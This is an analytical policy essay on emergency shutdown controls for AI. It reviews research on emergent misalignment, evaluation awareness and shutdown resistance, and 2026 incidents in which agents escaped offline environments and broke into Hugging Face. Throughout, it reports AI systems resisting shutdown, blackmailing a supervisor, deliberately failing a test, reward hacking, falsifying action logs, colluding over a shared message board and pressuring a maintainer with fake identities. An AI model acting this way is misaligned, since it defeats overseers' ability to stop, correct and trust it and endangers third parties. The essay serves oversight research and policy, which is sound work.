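Schreiber and Goldstein call the effect an avoidable product of overtraining. Betley's team had doubted that stopping training early would work, but based this on a single model with 32 billion weights, so Schreiber and Goldstein have the broader evidence. Still, a developer can stop at the right moment only if it is checking for misbehaviour in areas unrelated to the skill it is teaching.

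Other experiments show that the effect extends beyond code but is uneven. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found it after fine-tuning on bad advice in several fields, and subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning on risky financial advice raised a Llama model's share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect varied from question to question and was partly predictable from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning.

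Apparent repairs can also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a misaligned model on good financial advice. About 40 examples seemed to repair it and even to protect it against further bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the repaired model again.

Reward hacking does not reliably lead to wider misbehaviour. In an AISI study, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained open-weight models on coding tasks with deliberate loopholes. The models learned to exploit the loopholes in most set-ups, but broader misalignment appeared inconsistently. A model that cheats on its tests therefore needs investigating, but the cheating does not prove it will sabotage its developer.

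Inspecting the training data would not settle how a model will behave either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate sequences of numbers, removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned, even though an inspector reading all of that data would have seen only harmless numbers.

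These experiments show that a routine modification can change a model's behaviour in areas nobody is testing. Companies fine-tune models all the time, so the version that passed the safety tests may not be the version that is running. The experiments do not show that the models people use today are secretly malicious. The researchers induced the behaviour deliberately, mostly in models far weaker than the current frontier. A model can say AI should rule the world without having a plan to bring that about, and Betley's team cautions that its questions may not predict practical harm.

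### When a model can tell a test from real use

Developers can test a model's tendencies directly by putting it in many situations where it could misbehave and counting how often it does, but the results apply to real use only if the model behaves the same way there. On that assumption, a model that behaves well in all of 1,000 tests probably has a true rate of misbehaviour below 0.3%, by the usual statistical reasoning. But a model that can tell tests from real use may behave well only in tests, much as some drivers slow down only for speed cameras.

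*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure whether models can tell when they are being tested, and reports that frontier models often can. A model need not be conscious to "recognise" a test in this sense, which means only that its outputs or internal activity differ depending on whether it is in one.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) collects figures that developers have published. In roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it might be in a test. Researchers who examined a model's internal activity found signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark and 16% of a test for destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations with Claude. Counting only the cases in which a model mentions a test could therefore miss many in which it recognizes one.

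The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers altered the model's internal activity to suppress its tendency to say that it was in a test, it sometimes misbehaved more in scenarios designed to tempt it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed.

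*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study in which reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behavior. Research reviewed in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) found effects that differed in size and even direction between models. Evaluators therefore can't apply a standard correction to their results.

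Testing is useful even when a model recognises some of the tests. Suppose it recognised 260 of the 1,000 tests and would have behaved well in those regardless. The other 740 clean results would still suggest a rate of misbehaviour below about 0.4%. The problem is more serious if the model recognises the tests that matter most. A staged chance to sabotage a company or escape its network is likely to look artificial, because such chances rarely arise in ordinary work. A thousand good results might then be little evidence of what the model would do with a real chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports one case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

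Models' ability to recognise tests also makes it harder to tell whether a fix has worked. When OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research trained models not to act covertly, the covert behaviour declined, but the models also became better at recognising their situation. *The Evaluation Differential* notes that some of the apparent improvement may have come from this greater awareness. More realistic tests and monitoring of real use would help, but monitoring is useful only if someone can act on what it finds.

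### What looking inside a model can establish

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's outputs from its weights and internal activity. Mature methods could reveal a bad tendency even in a model that behaved perfectly in every test.

The existing version is already useful for studying known problems. Researchers have linked emergent misalignment to a pattern of internal activity they call a "toxic persona". In the Llama experiment on financial advice, they took a signal associated with honesty from the original model and added it to the misaligned one. This reduced the misaligned share of answers from 40.7% to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method, which is a substantial but incomplete improvement. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This might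 eventually help stop models from behaving differently when they recognize a test, but these researchers had created the problem themselves and knew what to look for.

Nobody can yet certify that a model has no dangerous tendencies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the available techniques rely on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead if researchers use them incorrectly. Computer scientists can't give a reliable numerical assurance that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Rao and colleagues found that the internal changes that earlier work had linked to emergent misalignment did not consistently match the model's behaviour. A warning sign inside a model is therefore a good reason to investigate, but not finding one is weak evidence that the model is safe. Most of these methods also require access to the weights, so only the developer of a hosted model,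 or someone the developer gives access to, can use them.

### New settings and other agents

Even a developer that understood a model's usual tendencies could not test every situation the model will meet. In an early example from Ganguli and colleagues, players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that they could get it to discuss any topic. Small changes can matter too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which putting a harmful request in the past tense got around a model's safeguards. In another study, fine-tuning models to sound warm, which looks like a harmless product decision, made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. The models still scored about as well as before on standard benchmarks, so the usual tests would not have revealed the problem.

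A model that interacts with other agents faces a much larger range of situations. Among 1,000 agents there are 499,500 possible pairs, and testing one agent alone covers none of them. An agent that readily accepts corrections from colleagues may be very helpful when those colleagues are people, but among other agents the same habit could spread one agent's mistake through the whole group.

The report focuses more on a simpler problem, which is that agents running on the same model share faults. If 10,000 clerks each have a 1% chance of mishandling an unfamiliar form, about 100 of them will probably do so. But if 10,000 agents running on the same weights receive the same form, nearly all may handle it correctly or nearly all may get it wrong. Even if the average error rate is the same, the agents are much more likely to cause an emergency.

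How bad that emergency is depends largely on things outside the model. The report singles out the systems the AI is connected to, the resources it can reach, and the actions it has permission to take.

### From uncertainty to a case for emergency controls

A sceptic could accept nearly all of this and still oppose emergency controls. Most of what models do is predictable on average, which is why businesses pay for them. People also depend on many things that nobody fully understands. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without a complete theory of how they work, because experience had taught them which doses were safe. On this view, a model should be judged by its track record, and an incomplete explanation of its inner workings does not justify a special law.

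This is a good answer to anyone who says the government needs a kill switch simply because nobody understands AI. But the comparison with medicine supports the sceptic less than it seems. An anaesthetic stays the same from one year to the next, whereas developers replace their models every few months, which means much of the track record comes from earlier models. A drug also can't recognise that it is in a clinical trial. And medicine has emergency controls. An anaesthetist monitors the patient throughout the operation, and regulators can withdraw a drug.

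The sceptic is right, though, that uncertainty alone doesn't justify mandatory controls. Supporters also need to show that a model could do severe harm, that the harm could come too quickly for ordinary repairs and lawsuits, and that an emergency control would prevent enough of it to justify the disruption. To justify a power to issue orders, they must also show that companies can't always be relied on to act for themselves. Uncertainty does explain why a control has value, because a developer that knew exactly what a model would do could make the right decision before release and would never need to change it.

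The value of an emergency control depends heavily on how likely an emergency is, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a serious emergency would do $20 billion in harm and a working control would prevent half of it. If the chance of such an emergency is 1 in 1,000 each year, the control is worth $10 million a year. If the chance is 1 in 50, it is worth $200 million. Nobody knows the true chance well enough to choose between these figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this kind of problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may make bad rules if they act early and may leave people unprotected if they wait.

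Lawmakers can manage the dilemma more easily if they treat the capability duty and the emergency order separately. Keeping controls in working order costs a hosting company relatively little, so general uncertainty about severe harm may be enough to justify the duty. An emergency order can take a service away from millions of people who have done nothing wrong, so issuing one should require evidence about the particular model, including what it has done and what it is connected to.

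## What experiments found when models were told to stop

Whether a model stops when told to bears directly on emergency controls. Rep. Lieu defended his bill partly by arguing that powerful systems can "resist human intervention". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, added in the announcement from Lieu's office that models in controlled tests had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid a shutdown. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* made a similar claim when the bill appeared.

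Most such claims come from experiments on 2025 models. The behaviour was real, but it is weak evidence that the models wanted to survive. The leading American models of 2026 do much better on comparable tests.

### The shutdown experiments of 2025

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models simple maths problems and a computer they could operate by typing commands. Partway through, the model received a notice that the machine would shut down, which would leave some problems unsolved. *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 trials.

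The researchers then told the models in advance to "allow yourself to be shut down", but three OpenAI models still interfered in some trials. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied when given this instruction, and Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never interfered, whether or not they had it. When the researchers used a clearer instruction to allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished, OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented it in 47% of tests.

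Palisade later ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, according to *Existential Indifference* (2026). *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises the resulting paper. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when nobody had told them to allow it. A simple instruction to allow it cut the rate to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted much more often. The figures for Grok 4 below come from Thorstad and from News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*.

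| What the researchers told Grok 4 | Trials in which it resisted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about allowing a shutdown | 93% |
| Allow the shutdown | 72% |
| Allow it even if this interferes with the task | 67% |
| Allow it ahead of any other instruction | 2% |
| Allow the shutdown (placed in the system prompt) | 97% |

The last row is odd because developers generally train models to give the system prompt more weight than a user's message. The system prompt contains the standing instructions of the company that builds a product on the model. Palisade had already found the same reversal in OpenAI's models and could not explain it. The reversal matters because a business that wanted its agent to obey stop requests would probably put that rule in the system prompt.

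Thorstad gives four reasons to interpret these results cautiously: nothing harmful would have happened if the model had kept running; the study used a single task; most of the resistance that survived a clear instruction came from Grok, one of 13 models; and other researchers eliminated that resistance with better instructions. The first two are good reasons to doubt that the percentages apply elsewhere. The third should reassure a regulator less, because Grok's maker, xAI, is one of only five American frontier developers, and a shutdown law has to work on even the least obedient model.

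### Blackmail in an invented company

Anthropic's 2025 report *Agentic Misalignment* tested whether models would resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The researchers gave a model access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* puts its blackmail rate at up to 96%, and models from other developers also blackmailed the supervisor. In a more extreme scenario, the model could cancel an emergency alert for an executive trapped in a room running out of oxygen. The tested models cancelled it about 60% of the time on average, News Ghana reports.

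In this experiment the model put pressure on the person who controlled a shutdown mechanism, without touching the mechanism itself. This is a separate problem for emergency controls because it could occur even where the mechanism works perfectly.

Anthropic has since investigated why Claude 4 behaved this way. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that nothing in training had rewarded blackmail. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations in which the model did not use tools or take actions. When it faced an ethical dilemma as an agent, it fell back on patterns from pre-training, treating the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acting as a fictional AI might. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

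Under this explanation, the blackmail looks more like poor role-play than a plan. The supervisor could still be harmed, because a model that continues the wrong story while it has access to a real company's email sends real messages.

### Were the instructions unclear?

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda offered a simpler explanation of Palisade's results. They argued that the user had asked the model to finish the maths and to accept a shutdown that would prevent this, without saying which mattered more. They rebuilt the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro and read its written reasoning. Whenever the model failed to comply after an advance warning, it had written that it needed to finish its task or save its progress.

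They then varied the instructions, with 1,000 trials of each version. Requesting the next problem would trigger the shutdown, so they counted the model as compliant only if it did so immediately. This was a stricter test than Palisade's, which counted only successful interference as resistance. With no advance warning, Gemini complied 7% of the time, and many of its failures were fairly innocent, such as submitting its answers early. A warning that it should allow a shutdown raised compliance to 84%. When the researchers said the shutdown took priority over everything else and explained that complying meant requesting the next problem, compliance reached 100%.

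Gemini's compliance stayed at 100% when the researchers told it that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown under the clearer instructions in 500 trials. When the researchers restored the original wording but moved the shutdown to after the model had handed in its answers, all three models complied every time.

Palisade replied that clearer instructions do not always work. According to Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, stronger wording reduced resistance in its autumn 2025 tests but often did not eliminate it. Palisade also pointed out that models in real use will often face conflicting instructions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had tried some of Palisade's clearer prompts and agreed that these worked less well than their own. They took this as further evidence that small changes in wording drive the result.

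The two groups' findings are easy to reconcile. Rajamanoharan and Nanda showed that a carefully written instruction can remove the behaviour from three models in one setting, but did not claim it would work everywhere. Palisade showed that an instruction most people would consider clear can fail. An operator in an emergency is more likely to type something like Palisade's version, and won't have 1,000 trials to improve it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda describe the danger as accident risk, meaning harm that neither the user nor the model intended.

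In the discussion below their post, one critic objected to the "ambiguity" explanation. The critic argued that a model that works out that staying on will help it finish its task is already reasoning in the way that worries safety researchers, and that an explicit instruction only outweighs that reasoning for now. The objection draws on instrumental convergence, an old argument that agents with very different goals may all come to avoid shutdown, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent is still running. A co-author replied that the model had made only a narrow inference about its current task, which is much less than a general habit of preserving itself.

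Thorstad objects to the old argument because an agent can have several goals at once, and if one of them is respecting people's wishes, that goal may outweigh the advantage of staying on. The argument is therefore a reason to test for resistance, but not a basis for predicting how much the tests will find.

### Lessons from research on apes

Researchers at AISI, a British government body, made a broader criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025). They compared research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers were excited, lived closely with their animals and remembered the best anecdotes. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted everything his chimpanzee Nim signed, he found that trainers had been prompting the right signs without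 realising it.

Summerfield and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in the AI work. They said it relied too much on striking examples, often lacked a comparison condition, rarely defined in advance what would count as scheming, and described models in terms of wishes and intentions that the results didn't support. They said the blackmail scenario put the model under heavy pressure and closed off other ways to reach its goal. The scenario therefore showed that a model could produce blackmail but gave little evidence of how often one would do so in ordinary use.

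They suggested a harmless equivalent to the shutdown conflict. A model told to recommend one dessert, then informed that another is better, may waver between the two. In their view, this has the same structure as a model wavering between finishing a task and shutting down.

The dessert comparison is a good objection to the first version of Palisade's experiment, where the instructions conflicted. It is a weaker objection to the trials in which the instructions ranked the two goals and some models still chose the wrong one. Even if the same confusion explains both the dessert and shutdown cases, a regulator has reason to care more about shutdowns, because a failed shutdown could leave a harmful agent running.

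Summerfield and colleagues argued that the importance of a danger should not change anyone's assessment of whether it exists, anticipating the objection that the stakes justify acting on weak evidence. They are right about the science, but a legislator may still reasonably require a precaution that imposes little burden.

Researchers who build these scenarios tend to defend them as a way to find faults worth fixing. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) examined newer models from six developers and found further failures in simulations, including a model secretly sabotaging work it had objected to. They call these failures early warning signs and stress that they deliberately searched for them. They also caution against ranking models by failure rate, since a model may score well only because nobody found the scenario in which it would fail.

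### Persistence and self-preservation

Suppose an agent is reorganising a hospital's files when a manager tells it to stop, and it carries on. If it is only persisting with the task, it should stop readily once the files are in order or if the manager says another system will finish them. If it has a drive to preserve itself, it should resist even when the work is done, and resist permanent replacement more than a pause. A test that only interrupts unfinished work would not distinguish between these explanations.

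The evidence for 2025 models mostly suggests that they resisted shutdown to finish their tasks rather than to survive. All three models that Google DeepMind tested accepted shutdown once they had finished. In a comment below Palisade's post, an independent experimenter described a rerun whose instructions in effect awarded the model its points for allowing the shutdown. Across Schlatter and colleagues' OpenAI models, including one at two settings, avoidance fell to 1 trial in 400. A warning that the model would never run again raised it only to 4 in 400. The experimenter had adjusted the wording for two of these models, so the rates probably understate avoidance. Still, the sharp drop when the scoring changed suggests that any survival drive was weak.

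A few results are harder to explain as persistence. When Palisade added the same kind of warning to its original instructions, every model it tested resisted more, although the researchers thought the models had probably recognised the situation as fictional. In *Agentic Misalignment*, some models resorted to blackmail when the threat of replacement was the only pressure on them. Fortune (2026) describes a study from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which seven models had a task that would lead to the shutdown of another AI model. All seven acted to protect it. Persistence can't explain that result, because finishing the task meant letting the other model be shut down, and neither can a simple drive for self-preservation. One possibility is that the models were imitating human loyalty, or stories about it.

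*Existential Indifference* describes a test in which Migliarini and colleagues asked models to judge whether a company should replace one AI system with another. Sometimes the model was the system in use, and sometimes it was the proposed replacement. A model that exaggerates the cost of switching only when it is the system being replaced shows a bias towards itself that an unfinished task cannot explain.

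Even a clear bias of this kind would not establish a motive. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) makes this point about its own shutdown test, in which a small model chooses between continuing and stopping. In Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?*, the psychologist Peter J. Marshall gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that keeps itself going by returning to its charger when its battery is low, but only because its designers built it to.

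A regulator has reason to care about both task persistence and self-preservation. An agent that breaks into a network to finish an assignment does the same damage as one that does it to avoid being shut down, and under the AI Kill Switch Act, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction is a ground for an order whatever the motive. The difference matters more for the remedy. Clear priorities and better training may be enough for a persistent agent, but a self-preserving one might act before any instruction arrived, for instance by hiding a fault that would get it switched off, so its operator could not rely on the agent's reports.

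### How the models of 2026 respond

The largest test of recent models, *ShutdownMod*, appeared in October 2026. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop at different points in records of AI agents working on software tasks, then asked a model what it would do next. The requests ranged from a plain "stop now" to a notice that the work had used 95% of its budget. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its authorised operator. They ran 63,000 tests across seven models, 150 tasks or recorded sessions, six kinds of request and ten interruption points.

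The models failed to stop in roughly 2% of cases. Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.1% on all three sets of tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at or below 0.3%. The open-weight models did worse, with Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B reaching 11.7% on one set and DeepSeek V4 Pro 8.5%. Even these rates are far below those Palisade found for o3 and Grok 4 without a clear instruction, but the two studies used tasks too different for the gap to be a measure of progress.

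In the set based on real programmers' sessions, nearly a fifth of the failures were mild, with the model agreeing to stop but choosing the "postpone" option. More worryingly, about 61% of the failures in that set came after the model had checked the signature and received confirmation that the request was genuine. In the set with the highest failure rate, the most common stated reason (39% of failures) was that the request looked suspicious, although few of those models had used the signature check. In each set, models explained roughly a quarter to a third of the failures by saying that the task came first or was nearly finished. In one case, Kimi K3 responded to the budget notice by trying to apply its fix before the money ran out.

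The signature check made a large difference. In an earlier round without it, Fable 5 failed to stop in 23% of tests on one set of tasks, and Qwen in 47.5%. But an agent should not obey every stop message, since an outsider could plant one to disrupt a company's work. When the researchers hid false stop requests in files the agents had to read, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 out of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed one. Without a way to check who is speaking, an agent that its owner can easily stop tends to be easy for a stranger to stop too. An emergency stop message therefore needs authentication, which neither House bill mentions in its list of controls.

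The developers' own results also show improvement. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in the original test. Kutasov and colleagues explain why a perfect score can mislead. Training on scenarios very similar to the test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Opus 4.5. Training that taught the reasons for good conduct, for instance through examples of thoughtful advice to people facing ethical dilemmas, carried over better to new situations.

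OpenAI tested something close to persistence, using a difficult or impossible task to see whether a model would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Sol stopped almost every time in ShutdownMod, so testing only whether a model obeys a stop request can miss its failure to stay within its limits before one arrives.

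Neither company treats the problem as solved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

### A model's refusal and a company's off switch

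None of these experiments shows that a company would be unable to cut off a model it hosts. In Palisade's tests, the shutdown mechanism was on the computer the model was operating. Biyani and colleagues blocked any commands a model proposed and recorded whether it agreed to stop. They did not test whether a running agent would actually stop, or whether a model would try to prevent a stop request from being sent.

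A developer can stop inference without the model's agreement, because the weights do nothing unless a computer runs them. Anthropic's withdrawal of its two models in June did not depend on how either would have answered a request to stop.

The two kinds of stop are harder to tell apart when an agent can access the systems that run it. In October, OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal models, after reading that its instance was about to shut down, had considered setting up an outside job to restart itself. The model dropped the idea and warned the researcher it was assisting, as IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026) reports. It did no harm, but a less cooperative model with enough permissions might have carried out the plan.

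A capability duty should therefore require a stop that works without the model's cooperation and that the model has no permission to access. Stop requests that the model carries out are still useful because they let an agent finish a task such as updating a patient's record, instead of leaving it half changed. But if a developer sent an authenticated request to 10,000 agents and 0.3% ignored it, the highest rate for GPT-5.6 Sol in ShutdownMod, about 30 would still be running. The developer would need a stop that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation to halt them.

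## What the incidents of 2026 showed

OpenAI had a stop of that kind in July 2026, and it worked, but staff used it only six days after the company's agents had finished breaking into Hugging Face. The incident is the best real-world evidence for the proposed laws, though it supports detecting and reporting problems more strongly than keeping an off switch.

### From a note in May to a break-in in July

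OpenAI published its account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. In May it was training several research models that it never planned to release. It intended most of the agents to work alone and gave many of them no internet access, but they shared one internal service from which they could install software.

On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing data file left a note on this service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the service into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the board and getting online. The leaders who handled the next security incident did not know about the board or understand why it mattered.

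On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents taking a hacking test and using the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. By then agents had administrator control of the shared service, and on 4 July their heavy use crashed it. OpenAI took it offline the next day, rebuilt it with tighter controls and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. A day later agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

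The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit software flaws to reach a protected piece of data called a flag. Agents that were stuck guessed that Hugging Face might hold something useful. On 10 July, one of them found 14 sets of Hugging Face login credentials exposed online and shared them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the company's servers, took internal credentials and copied four private code repositories.

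Hugging Face detected the break-in, stopped it on its own systems and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to its own agents, which had meanwhile gained administrator access to part of its research network. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. They linked the agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. It found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

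### What the agents were trying to do

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, concluded instead that the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic grader worked. Within hours of setting up the July message board, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed the grader would also check how they had got each flag.

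OpenAI's version of the grader did not make that check. The agents could have submitted their flags days earlier and passed, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack. One agent gave the others hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

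The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and were not paid, though they accepted free use of its models. They relied heavily on AI agents to read over a thousand very long transcripts, and they admit that these agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was lost. The broad picture is probably sound, but the exact counts are less certain.

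### Why it happened and why it went on so long

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked.

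Training had rewarded some of the same habits. In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent used a flaw in the set-up to copy the original and earned a high score. This elaborate kind of reward hacking became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model.

The agents also influenced one another. One agent noted that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, and paused. Another then posted "GO" on their shared board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part.

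OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It later found that the standing instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. If that reduction had applied evenly, about seven of the 700 attackers would have remained. Seven agents could still do damage, though they would have had far fewer other agents to learn from.

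OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used this software on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI says the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because the company improved its monitors during the investigation, when it knew what to look for. But it could have acted at the time on what staff saw in May and June.

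OpenAI's new rules address this failure. They require monitoring of reasoning whenever the company trains or tests tool-using models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default in June, when the staff on call needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

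OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. These are serious measures, and OpenAI says they have caused significant costs and delays, but they are voluntary, so a future management under more pressure could relax them.

### What a shutdown law would have changed

A capability duty alone would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI could have stopped the tests on 27 June but chose not to. The duty might have helped with the clean-up, which was slower than the first few hours suggest. Staff reported that all work with the model's family was shut down by 23 July. But OpenAI stopped training and running the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down one more little-used version from the same family. In late August it was still building tools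 to halt every test of a given kind across the company.

Lieu's bill contains roughly a list of ways to stop a model, but such a list doesn't deal with this problem. A developer also needs to know where every version is running and who has the authority to stop it at any hour, and a drill would show whether the developer knows these things.

Faster reporting after the alert of 19 July would have made little difference, since OpenAI told the public within two days. Reports of the unauthorised internet access in May or the alert in June would have been more useful. California's SB 53 would probably not have required either report, because nobody was hurt. The proposal from Newsom's advisers, to make developers report any loss of control within 48 hours, comes much closer to requiring them. A report at the end of May would have given officials about six weeks' warning.

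But a responder who thought the June activity wasn't worth stopping would probably not have thought it worth reporting to the government. A duty to report "loss of control" leaves too much to that person's judgement. It would work better if it listed specific events, such as an agent reaching the internet from an environment meant to be offline, or obtaining administrator rights that nobody gave it.

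A reporting law could also guarantee that outsiders can investigate incidents properly. METR gained access to OpenAI by invitation, and it admits that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search a model's training data for earlier cases of the same behaviour.

The break-in was over before Hugging Face announced it, so officials would have needed an earlier warning to stop it with an emergency order. The best time to issue one would have been between 5 and 7 July, when OpenAI knew that agents had taken over an internal service and was about to restart the tests. An official could have kept the tests suspended until someone understood what the agents had been doing. This would have prevented the break-in, but only if the official had judged the evidence better than OpenAI's security staff did.

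### The intrusion under the two bills

The AI Kill Switch Act requires a covered incident, and the intrusion fits one of the Act's four kinds very well. The agents pursued a goal that OpenAI did not intend, which counts as a loss-of-control scenario. The intrusion fits the other three kinds less well, because nobody has reported that the agents resisted a shutdown instruction, or that the attack killed anyone or came close to causing $100 million in damage.

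Whether the agents engaged in concealment is debatable. They did a lot of research into falsifying the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents were trying to fool the automatic grader, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. A lawyer could argue either way about whether a grader is a "monitoring mechanism".

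The bill's exclusion of structured testing is the harder problem. If the bill covers a model that OpenAI used only in-house, whether Homeland Security could have issued an order may depend on the date. It might have had grounds in May, because the notes came from training runs, which are arguably not tests. The July agents were certainly taking a test, but on the more sensible reading, the exclusion no longer applied once they had left the test environment on 8 July.

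The FRONTIER Act does not raise that question, because it expressly covers internal use. The intrusion also matches two of the bill's listed causes of catastrophe: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and evasion of the developer's control. The commerce secretary would have had to show a material risk of catastrophic harm, and the actual damage was nowhere near the bill's thresholds. The secretary could plausibly have argued that the same agents might have broken into a hospital network next, but OpenAI would have replied that it had already stopped them. After 25 July, the secretary would have struggled to call the risk imminent. An order would have made most sense as a condition on restarting the model.

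### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

Four days after OpenAI's disclosure, a similar problem began at AISI, a government body. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with seven models, between 25 and 28 July. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

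In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities to press the volunteer maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

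AISI's staff spotted unusual data leaving their systems on 28 July and ended all the runs within about an hour. That is a good example of an emergency control working, although the behaviour had begun up to three days earlier and nobody had been watching the runs live.

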